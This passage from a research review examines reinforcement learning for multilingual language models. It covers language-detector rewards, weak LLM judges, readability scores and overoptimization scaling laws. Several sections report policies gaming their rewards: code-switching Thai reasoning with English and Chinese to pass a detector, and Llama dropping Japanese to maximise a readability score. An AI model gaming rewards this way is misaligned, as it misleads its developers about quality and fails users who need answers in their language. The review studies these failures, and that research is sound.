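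Their results for Arabic, which was not a training language, suggest that the judge's reward made the model less likely to respond in the user's language. After one round, the model kept to Arabic in 73.9% of responses without the judge's reward but in only 33.3% with it. Three other variants with the judge's reward scored between 36% and 49%. After the second round, the figure was 11.0%. Spanish and Vietnamese, which were also not training languages, stayed at about 98% or higher, so the effect was not general.

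### Thai reasoning in three languages

*Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* applied M-Thinker's rewards to two other models, Qwen3 4B and 8B, in the same five languages. In the printed example, the policy was asked how often the reciprocal of an odd number has a finite decimal expansion. Its reasoning switched between Thai, English and Chinese, often within a sentence. The final answer, 202, was correct, and langdetect gave Thai a probability of 0.9999995.

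The deletion of Latin letters may explain why the English had no effect. But langdetect keeps Chinese, so the Thai must have outweighed the Chinese in the sampling. The researchers conclude that the policy used its stronger English and Chinese reasoning to satisfy the judge and added enough Thai to pass the check.

To measure how common such text was beyond this one example, the researchers counted the correct solutions that had at least a given share of their lines in the target language. They compared M-Thinker's rewards with their own method and with a simple bonus of 0.1 for a response in the right language.

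| Minimum share of lines | M-Thinker's rewards | Simple language bonus | Progressive code-switching |
|---|---|---|---|
| **0.80** | 38.2% | 31.6% | 37.9% |
| **0.90** | 34.0% | 30.2% | 37.1% |
| **0.95** | 22.9% | 27.2% | 34.3% |

These figures appear to come from the 8B model, because the 4B model trained with M-Thinker's rewards was correct only about 35% of the time. The 8B model was correct about 39% of the time, so nearly all its correct solutions had at least 80% of their lines in the target language. About two fifths of them had less than 95%. Correct solutions with 40% English lines were therefore rare. Actual mixing may be higher, because langdetect can also miss English words inside a Thai line.

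The simple bonus also depended on a language check of the whole response, yet the researchers found it largely effective. With the 8B model, about 98% of lines were in the target language, so a coarse detector is evidently not enough to cause the problem. The researchers blame the combination of such a detector with the judge's reward. This is plausible because a solution that follows the English one closely can earn up to twice as much. But M-Thinker's language penalty also differs from the simple bonus, and the researchers did not test that penalty without the judge.

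Zhang and colleagues got much worse results with the same kind of bonus. Their 1.5-billion-parameter model stopped using any of the five languages, and their 7-billion-parameter model kept four but never passed the check in Korean. These models lost the bonus by returning to other languages, so the detector was working as intended and the bonus was too weak.

### A test of the released models

Ki and colleagues tested the M-Thinker models that Zhang and colleagues released, rather than a reproduction. They used Lingua to count the solutions that contained more than one language. On school mathematics problems in 12 languages, these solutions made up 56.7% of the total before training, 70.2% after the first round of M-Thinker and 82.0% after the second. For the four training languages in the test, the share rose from 52.0% to 92.1%.

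They also print examples that a whole-response check scores as perfectly consistent. A German solution opens with "Let's solve the problem" and repeatedly switches back to English, and a Japanese one contains whole phrases in Chinese.

The increase is good evidence that mixing grew during training, but it may overstate the growth. Solutions in the training languages averaged about 5,900 characters after the second round, compared with 1,300 before training, and a longer text gives Lingua more chances to detect a second language, correctly or not. Also, a solution entirely in English does not count as mixed, so some of the increase could come from solutions that changed from pure English to mostly Thai.

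Length matters even more for the stricter measure that Ki and colleagues prefer, which tests every line and also individual words. A solution fails if even one line appears to be in the wrong language. If a detector misjudges 5% of lines at random, a solution with 5 lines passes 77% of the time and one with 50 lines only 8% of the time. M-Thinker scored close to zero in most languages on this measure, but its score on English problems also fell, from 90.0 to 54.4. Detector errors may have contributed to both results.

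For languages written in the Latin alphabet, the word test checks only for characters from other scripts, so it can't find English words in a Swahili solution. For other languages, it checks only for English words and would miss Chinese ones.

Both critiques of M-Thinker come from researchers with a rival method. *AdaMame* multiplies the reward for a correct answer if Lingua finds that the reasoning is in the user's language, and this multiplier grows during training. Lingua also checks the response as a whole here, but mixing did not increase. It was 34.6% after an initial imitation stage and 33.2% after reinforcement learning. No judge rewarded similarity to English, and the solutions in the training languages averaged only about 300 characters, which left less room for mixing.

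### Checking line by line

The rival method in *Efficient Multilingual Reasoning Transfer via Progressive Code-Switching* replaces the whole-response check with a line-level one. After removing formulas, it runs langdetect on each line and calculates

$$\mathrm{SLC} = \frac{\text{lines in the target language}}{\text{lines containing any natural language}}$$

Requiring a high share from the start would give the model little to learn from, because it begins by reasoning mostly in English. The researchers therefore translated 30% of the lines in English solutions into the target language and trained the model to imitate the mixed result. They then started reinforcement learning with a required share of 10%. Every 40 steps, they raised it by 10 percentage points, up to 95%, if at least 90% of the correct, well-formed solutions had met it.

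A correct solution received a reward of 1.1 if it met the required share and 1 if it did not. A wrong solution received 0.1 in any language, so writing fluent Thai without solving the problem brought no language bonus. Solutions with faulty formatting or heavy repetition received nothing. When the researchers replaced the rising requirement with a bonus proportional to the share of lines, the output language changed faster, but accuracy was lower throughout training.

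With the 4B model, M-Thinker's rewards produced slightly more correct answers than the new method (35.2% against 33.0%), but far fewer correct answers with 90% of their lines in the target language (23.4% against 32.3%). The comparison favours the new method because only that method was trained on the measure that decided the result. M-Thinker's own evaluation has the same weakness, although the line-level check used here is harder to satisfy with mixed text.

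A policy could still exploit the new check by packing its English into one very long line. The researchers looked for this and found that the longest lines were longer than with the other methods in four of the five languages, averaging 223 tokens in French compared with 145 under M-Thinker. However, when they used DeepSeek-V3 to check the longest line of each solution, it found mixed languages in only 0.7–1.6% of cases. This makes that exploit unlikely, but they did not run the same test on shorter lines, where langdetect could also miss a few English words.

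### Mixing and the amount of data

None of these experiments trained a policy in one of the languages with the least text. French, Portuguese, Japanese and Korean all have plenty. Ki and colleagues class Thai as low-resource, but it has about 128,000 Wikipedia articles, compared with 48,000 in Swahili. They tested their models in Swahili, Telugu and Bengali but did not train them in those languages, so no policy could learn to exploit a detector's errors there.

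Within the five languages, mixing also did not increase steadily as data became scarcer. When the 4B model trained with M-Thinker's rewards, about 74% of its correct Thai solutions had at least 90% of their lines in Thai, but only 28% of its correct French solutions had that share in French. French may have scored lower partly because it shares an alphabet with other European languages, which makes a short French line easier to misidentify than a short Thai one.

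## Whether training against a weak judge damages fluency

In the most direct test so far, training against a weak judge did not make the policy's writing less fluent, but the policy already wrote the language well. One might expect fluency to decline because a judge with a poor command of the language would not penalize clumsy sentences. A language detector would not catch them either, since it can confirm that an answer is in Norwegian but not that it reads naturally to a Norwegian.

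### Clumsy, empty and repetitive text

Researchers need different tests for three faults that are easy to confuse. Disfluent text has bad grammar or unnatural wording, such as an English idiom translated word for word. Empty text contains nothing useful, though it may be grammatical. Repetitive text keeps repeating the same points or phrases, even if each sentence is fine on its own. A judge that is poor at assessing grammar may still detect that an answer doesn't address the question, and software can count repeated phrases in any language.

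Kirouane and Petrocheilos, who trained models to reason in Greek, found both empty and repetitive text. Before reinforcement learning, they wrote 28 attacks on their own reward, and fluent Greek filler with no calculation received full marks under a draft version. They fixed this by requiring the reasoning to contain an intermediate value that did not just restate the answer.

Repetition was harder to measure because each measure tried mostly reflected the length of the text. It was also not always a fault. Penalizing repetition as the models wrote lowered accuracy by 0.4 points for the original model and by 9.7 points for the one trained on Greek, which apparently needed some of its repeated text to reach the answer.

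### A Norwegian policy and its disfluent judge

Samuel and colleagues started from NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter model with extensive pretraining on Norwegian. They first trained it briefly on 1,000 English conversations to teach it to respond to prompts. At each step of reinforcement learning, NorMistral wrote eight answers to each of 128 machine-translated prompts. Mistral Nemo, a multilingual model that writes poor Norwegian, scored the answers out of 10, using a human-written English answer as a reference. NorMistral never trained on a translated answer.

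For comparison, the researchers fine-tuned the same starting model on machine-translated answers to the same prompts. Five native speakers then compared outputs from the policy, the fine-tuned model and Mistral Nemo on 100 prompts, which gave 300 pairs. The researchers told them to judge only fluency and ignore accuracy and completeness, so the results don't show whether the answers were empty.

The policy won 67.5% of comparisons against the fine-tuned model and 91.8% against its own judge, counting a tie as half a win. About a third of the comparisons against the fine-tuned model were ties, so the policy won about half outright and lost about a sixth.

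The annotators did not rate the policy as it was before reinforcement learning, so their ratings can't show whether its fluency changed. To measure that change, Samuel and colleagues trained an automatic fluency scorer. Its training data paired learners' sentences with corrected versions, and original sentences with versions translated into English and back. Where the annotators had a clear preference, the scorer agreed with them 85.5% of the time. Like the policy, the scorer was based on NorMistral, so it could miss some of the policy's errors.

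In a run with the larger Mistral Large as judge, the policy's fluency score rose from 87.5% to about 93% in the first 50 steps and then stayed there. The low starting score came mainly from answers in English. When asked in Norwegian to describe Eurovision, the untrained policy replied in English and ended with three nearly identical sentences. By step 50, it always replied in Norwegian.

This is the reverse of English leakage, but the judge's instructions explicitly encouraged it by capping any English reply to a Norwegian prompt at 2 points out of 10. The result therefore doesn't show how a disfluent judge would score English replies without such a rule.

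### Eight judges with different levels of Norwegian

Samuel and colleagues repeated the training with seven other judges to check whether Mistral Nemo was a special case. The table shows each judge's own scores in Norwegian and the fluency of the policy trained against it.

| Judge | Judge's fluency | Policy's fluency | Judge's reading comprehension | Judge's writing tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
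| **Qwen 2.5 14B** | 39.0 | 93.1 | 89.6 | 43.5 |
| **Qwen 2.5 32B** | 43.2 | 93.9 | 91.7 | 59.9 |
| **Qwen 2.5 72B** | 50.7 | 92.9 | 92.0 | 75.2 |
| **Llama 3.1 8B** | 62.8 | 92.9 | 86.4 | 50.0 |
| **Mistral Nemo 12B** | 67.0 | 92.2 | 87.5 | 29.7 |
| **Mixtral 8x22B** | 70.9 | 92.1 | 91.3 | 20.2 |
| **Mistral Large 123B** | 83.4 | 94.2 | 90.0 | 70.4 |
| **Llama 3.3 70B** | 84.2 | 93.5 | 90.7 | 57.7 |

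The judges' fluency scores ranged from 39.0 to 84.2, while the policies trained against them scored between 92.1 and 94.2. The correlation between judge and policy fluency was only 0.067. Qwen 2.5 14B wrote the least fluent Norwegian of the eight judges, but its policy was as fluent as most of the others.

Samuel and colleagues also see no clear relation between the policies' fluency and the other two measures. However, the figures in the table give a correlation of about 0.77 between a judge's score on writing tasks and its policy's fluency. With only eight judges, that could be chance. The policies also differ in fluency by just two points, so a better judge made at most a small difference.

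All eight judges understood Norwegian well, scoring at least 86% on reading comprehension. The experiment therefore shows that a judge that understands a language but writes it badly can still train a fluent policy. It did not test judges that often misunderstand the answers, which is a realistic concern for languages such as Yoruba, where LLM judges have agreed poorly with people.

### Why overlooking errors differs from rewarding them

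A judge that overlooks grammar errors does not necessarily make them more common. To a first approximation, an update changes the average amount of any trait $f$ in the policy's outputs according to

$$\Delta\,\mathbb{E}[f(y)] \;\propto\; \mathrm{Cov}\big(f(y),\,A(y)\big)$$

where $f(y)$ could be the number of grammar errors per sentence in output $y$, and $A(y)$ is the output's advantage. If the judge's scores have nothing to do with grammar, the covariance is close to zero, and errors become neither more nor less common apart from random drift.

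Errors spread only if the judge rewards them or rewards something that tends to come with them. For example, a judge that rewards technical detail could spread errors if the policy makes more of them when writing about technical subjects.

Fine-tuning makes the example answers more probable, including any odd phrasing they contain. Reinforcement learning trains the policy on its own outputs, so it only shifts probability among texts that the policy already produces. A model with extensive Norwegian pretraining produces mostly fluent texts. Samuel and colleagues consider this the main reason that fluency held.

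The penalty for drifting from the starting model probably helped too. Its coefficient $\beta$ was 0.01, and it was computed from both models' probabilities for every possible next token, which estimates the KL divergence more precisely than using only the sampled token. But the translation policy in *Mending the Holes* collapsed with the same $\beta$, so the penalty is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

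The reward also depended partly on style. The judge's instructions did not mention fluency by name, but the criteria included whether the text was easy to read and flowed without repetition. The instructions also called for low scores for answers that were far too long. Training without these criteria might have produced more padding or repetition.

Fluency could still decline with much longer training. If a judge slightly preferred unnatural wording, the effect could be too small to notice at first but build up over many updates.

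### The effect of translated training data

In the Norwegian study, translated examples damaged fluency more clearly than weak judges did. Translations often carry traces of the source language, which linguists call translationese. After fine-tuning on translated answers, the Norwegian model began one reply with the equivalent of "First held in 1956, the Eurovision Song Contest is..." This word order is normal in English but almost ungrammatical in Norwegian.

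The amount of damage depended on the translation system. The fine-tuned model's fluency score was 85.7% with the best system that Samuel and colleagues tried and 68.2% with the smallest. Reinforcement learning did not fully remove the habits that the model picked up from even a little translated text. When they translated the 1,000 conversations from the first stage into Norwegian, the policy reached 91.0% after reinforcement learning, compared with 94.2% when the conversations were in English.

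Research on Swedish suggests the same. In *Preferences for Idiomatic Language are Acquired Slowly — and Forgotten Quickly*, Kunz (2026) tested whether models assign a higher probability to natural Swedish than to a less natural version. The models learned to prefer idiomatic wording more slowly than they learned correct grammar, and this preference weakened after training on machine-translated instructions.

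Translationese could also affect how a judge scores. *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* (Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann, 2026) found that smaller models often favoured translationese over an idiomatic alternative. The models chose the idiomatic version more often when they did not see the English source.

The judges in the Norwegian study saw an English reference answer, which might have made them favour Norwegian that followed the English wording. If so, the effect was too weak to lower the policy's fluency score. It could matter more for a policy that often produces translationese, because the judge would have more of it to reward.

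### Policies that are weak in the language

Reinforcement learning can preserve fluency only if the policy already has some. Samuel and colleagues say that their method cannot suddenly teach a model to write fluently, at least without a reward for fluency. If the policy makes errors in every sentence it writes in a language, avoiding damage would not be enough to make its writing fluent.

In *Improving Low-Resource Machine Translation via Round-Trip Reinforcement Learning*, Attia and Fikri (2026) trained two small versions of NLLB, a translation model that covers 200 languages, on five low-resource languages and Russian. Each model translated an English sentence into the other language and then back into English. The reward measured how closely the final English matched the original, so it didn't score the translation in between.

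The model could hack this reward by writing nonsense in Wolof that it could still turn back into the right English. To check for this, Attia and Fikri used separate language models, each trained on a single language, to measure how probable the translations were.

| | Log-probability before | Log-probability after |
|---|---|---|
| **Central Aymara** | −20.03 | −19.87 |
| **Wolof** | −18.26 | −18.07 |
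| **Dyula** | −17.53 | −16.43 |
| **Friulian** | −19.23 | −19.09 |
| **Bhojpuri** | −14.93 | −14.97 |
| **Russian** | −15.64 | −15.37 |

The translations became slightly more probable in every language except Bhojpuri. They also moved closer to human references, so the model had evidently not turned the other language into a private code. The smaller model's score on chrF++, which measures overlap in characters and words, rose from 18.0 to 22.5 in Dyula and from 20.7 to 24.0 in Wolof.

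This is encouraging for low-resource languages, but it is weaker evidence than the Norwegian ratings. A language model can assign a high probability to dull or repetitive text, and no native speakers rated the translations. Attia and Fikri also describe the training as acting on the translation back into English. If so, the training put little direct pressure on the Wolof or Dyula text, and rewarding that text directly could have a different effect.

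Ratings by native speakers are rare in low-resource languages. Samuel and colleagues cite Sainz and colleagues (2025), who had Basque speakers assess fluency, but only after supervised fine-tuning. Samuel and colleagues also cite a study in which annotators rated fluency after the answers were translated into English, which would hide most errors in the original language. The native speakers in *Mending the Holes* did not rate fluency separately.

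### Rewarding native-like style

Scoring fluency directly could improve a weak policy's writing, but it also gives the policy a new score to exploit. In *MENLO*, Whitehouse, Ruder and colleagues (2025) trained a judge on human ratings of answers in 47 language varieties. They then used it to train Qwen3 4B to write more like a native speaker. For each prompt, the policy wrote eight answers, and the judge compared them in pairs for fluency, tone, or tone suited to the local culture.

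Native speakers of ten languages then compared answers from before and after training. They preferred the trained policy's answer in 55.7% of cases and the original model's in 35.2%. Their average rating rose from 3.31 to 3.67 on a scale from 1 to 5. For the same languages, the average rating from an LLM judge not used in the policy's training rose more than twice as much, from 3.36 to 4.22.

Whitehouse and colleagues suspect that the judges favour a "stylistic caricature" of native-like writing. A policy might, for instance, use more local expressions than a native speaker would. Human ratings also rose, so overall quality had not started to fall. But native speakers did not see all of the improvement that the LLM judge reported, and further training could widen the gap. The published human results combine fluency and tone, so we can't tell from them whether grammar improved.

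The ten languages in which native speakers checked the training were among the better-resourced of the 47, and included German, Hindi, Thai and Vietnamese. They did not include Bengali, where the judge was least reliable. It picked the right outcome (better, worse or equal) in only 37.9% of Bengali pairs, little better than guessing.

### A readability score that favoured English

Training can also favor surface quality over the rest of the reward. *MO-GRPO* (Ichihara, Jinnai and colleagues, 2025) trained three models to translate English into easily readable Japanese. The reward was the sum of BLEURT, which scores translation quality, and jReadability, which scores how easy the Japanese is to read.

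GRPO standardizes the total, so the score that varies more has more influence. If the scores are uncorrelated, the correlation between score $i$ and the advantage is

$$\mathrm{Corr}(R_i, A) = \frac{\sigma_i}{\sigma}$$

where $\sigma_i$ is the standard deviation of that score and $\sigma$ that of the total. Suppose one score has a standard deviation of 1 and the other of 5. The total then has a standard deviation of about 5.1, and the correlations are about 0.20 and 0.98, so the policy learns almost entirely from the second score. In the Japanese experiment, readability varied more than BLEURT. The table shows the results before and after training, with GPT-4o-mini as judge of overall quality.

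| | Sarashina 2.2 3B | Qwen2.5 3B | Llama 3.2 3B |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Translation quality (BLEURT)** | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.67 → 0.65 | 0.65 → 0.60 |
| **Readability** | 0.70 → 0.86 | 0.66 → 0.74 | 0.67 → 0.90 |
| **Wins against the untrained model** | 66.0% | 53.0% | 35.6% |

Readability rose and BLEURT fell in all three models. The Japanese model Sarashina still improved overall according to GPT-4o-mini, whereas Llama got worse. Llama learned to avoid difficult Japanese words and eventually stopped writing in Japanese. One English paraphrase of the source scored 0.99 for readability and still scored 0.57 on BLEURT.

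The same thing happened when Llama trained on translation into Chinese with a different readability score. The share of its outputs not in Chinese rose from 14.7% to 68.7%. With a large penalty for such outputs, the share fell to 1.2%. Ichihara and colleagues' proposed method, which standardizes each score separately before adding them, reduced it to 5.6% without a penalty. In Japanese, this method also raised Llama's win rate to 68.8%.

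Japanese and Chinese have plenty of data, and the three models started with almost the same BLEURT score in Japanese, so these results provide little evidence about the effects of data scarcity. They do show that rewarding readability can defeat its purpose when the scorer accepts text in another language. The researchers did not have people rate the translations, so it is unclear how natural the text that remained in Japanese and Chinese was.

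### What changed in Greek reasoning

Fine-tuning on examples from another model does not always harm fluency. Kirouane and Petrocheilos fine-tuned four models from Alibaba, OpenAI and NVIDIA on about 118,000 mostly Greek examples, half of which included reasoning. Other models wrote nearly all of that reasoning, mostly by solving the problems afresh in Greek. The researchers avoided translated reasoning because it tended to turn into tidy summaries.

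Before fine-tuning, the models with a reported figure never reasoned in Greek, even when the question was in Greek. Afterwards, all four models reasoned in Greek in 97–98% of cases. An LLM judge also checked grammar on 58 short tasks. The two NVIDIA models improved most, from 13 correct answers to 27 and from 12 to 29. The OpenAI model rose from 32 to 40, and the Alibaba model, which had the best Greek to begin with, rose from 41 to 42.

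In Norwegian, fine-tuning on translated answers made a fluent model less fluent. The Greek results suggest that a model with poor grammar can gain from examples better than its own writing. Whether the examples are better than the model's own writing may therefore matter more than the choice between fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. However, the two studies used different tests, and an LLM judge gave the Greek grammar scores.

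After fine-tuning, the Alibaba model also omitted the requested answer line in 24.1% of cases and leaked the answer into its reasoning in 3.5%. Reinforcement learning with a reward for correctness, format and finishing on time reduced these rates to 2.5% and zero. The rates barely changed in a control run with random rewards, so the improvement came from the reward and not just from more training. The model still reasoned in Greek in 98.2% of cases, although training used no language reward or KL penalty.

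Accuracy rose from 73.7% to 77.2% during reinforcement learning, but this gain may be chance, since the researchers had earlier found that changing only the random seed in fine-tuning could move a similar score by 7.7 points. Accuracy also doesn't measure whether the Greek got better or worse. The researchers reported grammar results for the models before and after fine-tuning, but not after reinforcement learning, and nobody rated the reasoning for fluency.

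While preparing the reward, Kirouane and Petrocheilos found that an automatic scorer can penalize good Greek even without a judge. Greek uses a full stop to separate thousands, so 17.500 means seventeen thousand five hundred, but their scorer parsed it as 17.5. On one test, it wrongly rejected five of the six answers that used this format. The researchers fixed this before training, because otherwise the reward would have pushed the policy to write numbers in the English style.

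## How the overoptimization curve should move with a language's resources

A good result at one stopping point is weak evidence of how much a model can be optimized against a reward before overoptimization lowers its true quality. Researchers have studied this in English by plotting true quality against the amount of optimization, which typically gives a curve with a peak. Scarce data in a language could lower that peak, make it come sooner, or both.

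### The curve in English

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) worked out formulas for this curve in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human ratings at every stage would have cost too much, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human judgement. This "gold" model labelled 100,000 pairs of outputs, and they used most of these labels to train smaller proxy reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimized a policy against a proxy and recorded how the gold score changed.

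They did this with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, in which the policy writes $n$ outputs and the proxy picks the one it scores highest. Best-of-n leaves the policy's weights alone, but picking still changes which outputs a user sees. The resulting KL divergence depends only on $n$:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

With natural logarithms, this is about 1.8 for 16 samples and 5.9 for 1,000. Gao and colleagues define $d$ as the square root of the KL divergence and found that the gain in gold score follows

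$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d), \qquad R_{\mathrm{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d)$$

$a$ measures how quickly quality rises at first, and $b$ measures how strongly the proxy's errors then reduce it. The researchers chose the best-of-n formula using data up to $n = 1{,}000$, and the formula then predicted the results up to $n = 60{,}000$.

Larger proxy reward models led to higher peaks. In reinforcement learning, $a$ hardly depended on the proxy's size, so the difference came from $b$. More preference data also raised gold scores and reduced overoptimization, but less regularly. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, proxies of every size were barely better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons helped, while training four times on the same ones did not.

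Overoptimization also occurs without a separate reward model. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains the policy directly on pairs of preferred and rejected outputs. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the reinforcement learning formula also fits such methods, using win rates judged by GPT-4 to measure quality. Correcting for length did not prevent overoptimization and may have made it worse.

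### A lower and earlier peak

The best-of-n curve peaks where its slope, $a - 2bd$, is zero. This gives

$$d^* = \frac{a}{2b}, \qquad R(d^*) = \frac{a^2}{4b}$$

The gain returns to zero at $d = a/b$, which is twice the distance at the peak and four times the KL divergence there. The table applies these formulas to two invented scorers, one strong in the language of the outputs and one weak. The weak scorer has a lower $a$, because its scores follow quality less closely, and a higher $b$, because it has more errors to exploit.

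| | Strong scorer | Weak scorer |
|---|---|---|
| **$a$ and $b$** | 1 and 0.25 | 0.7 and 0.35 |
| **KL divergence at the peak** | 4 | 1 |
| **Samples at the peak** | about 147 | about 6 |
| **Gain at the peak** | 1 | 0.35 |
| **Gain with 147 samples** | 1 | 0 |

A developer who chose 147 samples because that worked best with the strong scorer would get no benefit with the weak one. With more than 147 samples, the weak scorer would pick outputs worse than the policy's average output.

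In reinforcement learning, the peak is at $d^* = e^{a/b - 1}$, so it can be very sensitive to $b$. If $a$ is 1 and $b$ rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the KL divergence at the peak falls from 7.4 to 3.8. A modest increase in exploitable errors would roughly halve how far training can go, measured in KL divergence, before overoptimization begins.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

A less accurate scorer does not necessarily have an earlier peak. Suppose that its errors are pure noise, so that score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation $\rho$. The share of random pairs it ranks correctly is then

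$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{\arcsin \rho}{\pi}$$

An accuracy of 85% implies a correlation of 0.89, and 70% implies 0.59. The best of 16 random outputs is on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing with the more accurate scorer would gain 1.57 standard deviations (0.89 × 1.77), and choosing with the less accurate one would gain 1.04 (0.59 × 1.77). The less accurate scorer would need about 160 outputs to match what the more accurate one achieves with 16.

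Noise of this kind flattens the curve but never makes it fall. Gao and colleagues show that if the proxy's errors are independent of quality and normally distributed, expected quality always rises with the proxy score. They attribute the fall mainly to outputs unlike those in the proxy's training data, where its scores no longer track quality. Lower accuracy in a language on a benchmark such as M-RewardBench is therefore a reason to expect smaller gains, but not by itself an earlier peak.

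True quality falls only if the scorer makes systematic errors that the search can find. In a low-resource language, even ordinary outputs may have been rare in the scorer's training data, so the scorer could be unreliable from the start.

To see how such errors change the curve, suppose that a scorer is 85% accurate on Yoruba answers but always ranks an English answer above them, and that an English answer is worth 3 standard deviations less to the user than an average Yoruba one. The table shows the expected quality of the chosen answer, in standard deviations from the average Yoruba answer, for policies that write different shares of their answers in English.

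| Samples | No English | 1% English | 5% English |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1** | 0.00 | −0.03 | −0.15 |
| **3** | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.22 |
| **10** | 1.37 | 0.95 | −0.38 |
| **16** | 1.57 | 0.89 | −0.99 |
| **50** | 2.00 | 0.03 | −2.61 |

With 1% English, quality peaks at 10 samples, and with 5% it peaks at 3. The scorer is the same in every column, so the position of the peak also depends on the policy. A 5% share is realistic for a weak policy, since LLaMAX3 wrote 7.67% of its translations in the wrong language before training.

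The scorer's accuracy on random pairs of the policy's own outputs would fall only from 85% to about 83% if 1% of the outputs were in English, and to 77% if 5% were. To predict the peak, a developer would need to know which bad outputs the scorer overrates and how often the policy produces them.

### How much preference data matters

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derived a limit on how much quality a given amount of preference data can add. If the data contain $M$ comparisons and the policy may move a KL divergence of $K$ from its starting point, the gain is at most

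$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1 + 2pM)\}}$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of true quality and $p$ is the share of possible outputs that are relevant to a given prompt. The reasoning is that $M$ comparisons contain information about at most $2M$ outputs, of which about $2pM$ are relevant to the prompt. The best of $m$ random outputs is on average no more than about $\sqrt{2\log m}$ standard deviations above the mean, so more optimization cannot help once the data have run out.

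They tested this with a 70-billion-parameter gold reward model and proxies of up to 4 billion parameters, trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons. The peak gain grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$, though $\log M$ fitted almost as well. The pattern also held when random noise reversed about a third of the labels.

By this rule, scarcity has a fairly mild effect. Cutting the data from 300,000 comparisons to 3,000 lowers $\sqrt{\log M}$ by 20%. It lowers $\log M$, which Aouad and colleagues recommend as a guide to how far a policy should move, by 37%. These percentages are only rough, because they leave out $p$ and the constants in the fitted curves.

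Low-resource languages often have far fewer than 3,000 comparisons. Ghosal and colleagues consider large-scale preference training impractical in these languages, which is why developers rely on English data. Only the product $pM$ matters in the formula, so if 1% of 300,000 English comparisons were informative about answers in Bodo, the full set would be as informative as 3,000 fully informative comparisons. This is only an analogy, because Aouad and colleagues define $p$ for prompts, not languages. Their theory also assumes that the quality of each output is independent of the others, so it does not cover a scorer that consistently overrates English.

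Training new reward models on fresh comparisons can delay the fall in quality. Gao and colleagues calculate that splitting reinforcement learning into $k$ rounds, with a new reward model for each, would add $b\,d\log k$ to the final quality, assuming that $a$ and $b$ stay the same between rounds. The benefit grows with $b$, so it would be greatest in languages where the reward model is easiest to exploit. New comparisons may also be hardest to collect in those languages.

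### Starting points, tokens and weak judges

Comparing curves between languages can mislead even if the scorer is equally good in all of them, partly because policies start at different levels. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, a policy with 6 billion parameters gained less from optimization than one with 1.2 billion, although both peaked at almost the same KL divergence. A policy that is weak in a language may likewise gain more simply because it has more room to improve. *English is Not All You Need* (2026) similarly reports that, as training languages were added in multilingual training on mathematics and software tool calls, accuracy improved most in low-resource languages and levelled off in high-resource ones.

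Output quality also varies more in some languages. Khairi, D'souza and colleagues (2025), in *When Life Gives You Samples*, drew five answers per prompt from Aya Expanse 8B and compared them with the answer the model gives when it always chooses the most probable token. In English, the best of the five scored 25.4% higher on average and the worst 37.7% lower. In other languages, the best scored 37.2% higher and the worst 44.5% lower. When the spread is wider, the choice of answer affects quality more, so the accuracy of the scorer matters more.

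Tokenization affects the horizontal axis of the curve because an output's KL divergence is the sum of the divergences at each token. If a policy has drifted by 0.02 per token, a 200-token English answer has a KL divergence of 4. Somide's count for GPT-5's tokenizer implies that the same answer in Amharic would take about 1,480 tokens, for a KL divergence of 29.6. If quality peaked at the same training step in both languages, the Amharic peak would appear much farther right on the plot. A penalty with the same $\beta$ would also hold the Amharic policy back more.

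The real distortion is probably smaller, because many of the extra tokens are word fragments that are easy to predict once the word has begun, so they add little to the KL divergence. Dividing by the number of tokens could therefore overcorrect. Best-of-n avoids this problem because its KL formula depends only on the number of samples.

Tokenization may affect preference training too. In *CAPO*, Pokharel, Tao and Agrawal (2025) argue that DPO produces larger reward differences between good and bad answers in English than in Nepali, because the two languages split into tokens at different rates. They reject dividing by length as unfair to languages with longer tokenizations. Their method adds a term based on the ratio of the two answers' log-probabilities. On average over eight languages, it ranked the preferred answer first 16% more often than DPO.

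That result is weak evidence about tokenization. Nepali was not among the eight languages, and the gain over DPO tended to be larger where the good and bad answers differed more in wording, which is an alternative explanation for the gain. The new term also seems to work against its stated purpose. Log-probabilities are negative, so the ratio falls as the preferred answer becomes more probable, but Pokharel and colleagues say it rises.

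The vertical axis shows true quality as measured by a judge, which may have the same gaps as the proxy. A curve that never falls is therefore reassuring only if the ratings came from people or from a judge that agrees with them in that language.

### Best-of-n results across languages

Wu, Balashankar and colleagues (2024), in *Reuse Your Rewards*, came closest to plotting such curves. They trained reward models on human ratings of summaries in English, German, Spanish, Russian, Turkish and Vietnamese, then used each one to optimize a policy in all six languages. When they plotted win rates against KL divergence, they found no clear relationship and concluded that they had not observed overoptimization.

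However, the plot compares finished policies for different language pairs rather than following one policy during optimization, so it could miss a rise and fall within a language. Wu and colleagues also note that all six languages are relatively high-resource.

Wu and colleagues also found that a reward model trained in a different language sometimes produced a better policy than one trained in the policy's own language, which complicates the idea that a scorer from another language is riskier. They suggest that a reward model may learn to favour particular words, and that a policy in the same language can exploit this bias while a policy in another language rarely uses those words. In support, they found that word counts predicted a reward model's scores better in its own language, though only slightly ($R^2$ of 0.65 against 0.63). If they are right, a policy in a low-resource language could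 find it harder to exploit an English reward model through word choice, though it could still switch to English.

A reward model's accuracy on another language's ratings also barely predicted the win rate of the resulting policy (a rank correlation of 0.1). Gao and colleagues found weak evidence that proxies with the same loss on held-out comparisons are equally robust to optimization. The multilingual results give little reason to assume that this also holds between languages.

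*Test-Time Scaling with Repeated Sampling Improves Multilingual Text Generation* (Gupta and Srikumar, 2025) tested more samples and included languages with less data. Six models answered open-ended prompts in nine languages, including Punjabi and Telugu, and reward models trained only on English preferences picked the best of up to 100 answers. Gemini 2.0 Flash compared each chosen answer with a single random one. Gains mostly levelled off at around 25 samples. With the better reward model, wins exceeded losses by more than 20 percentage points at 100 samples for all six answering models.

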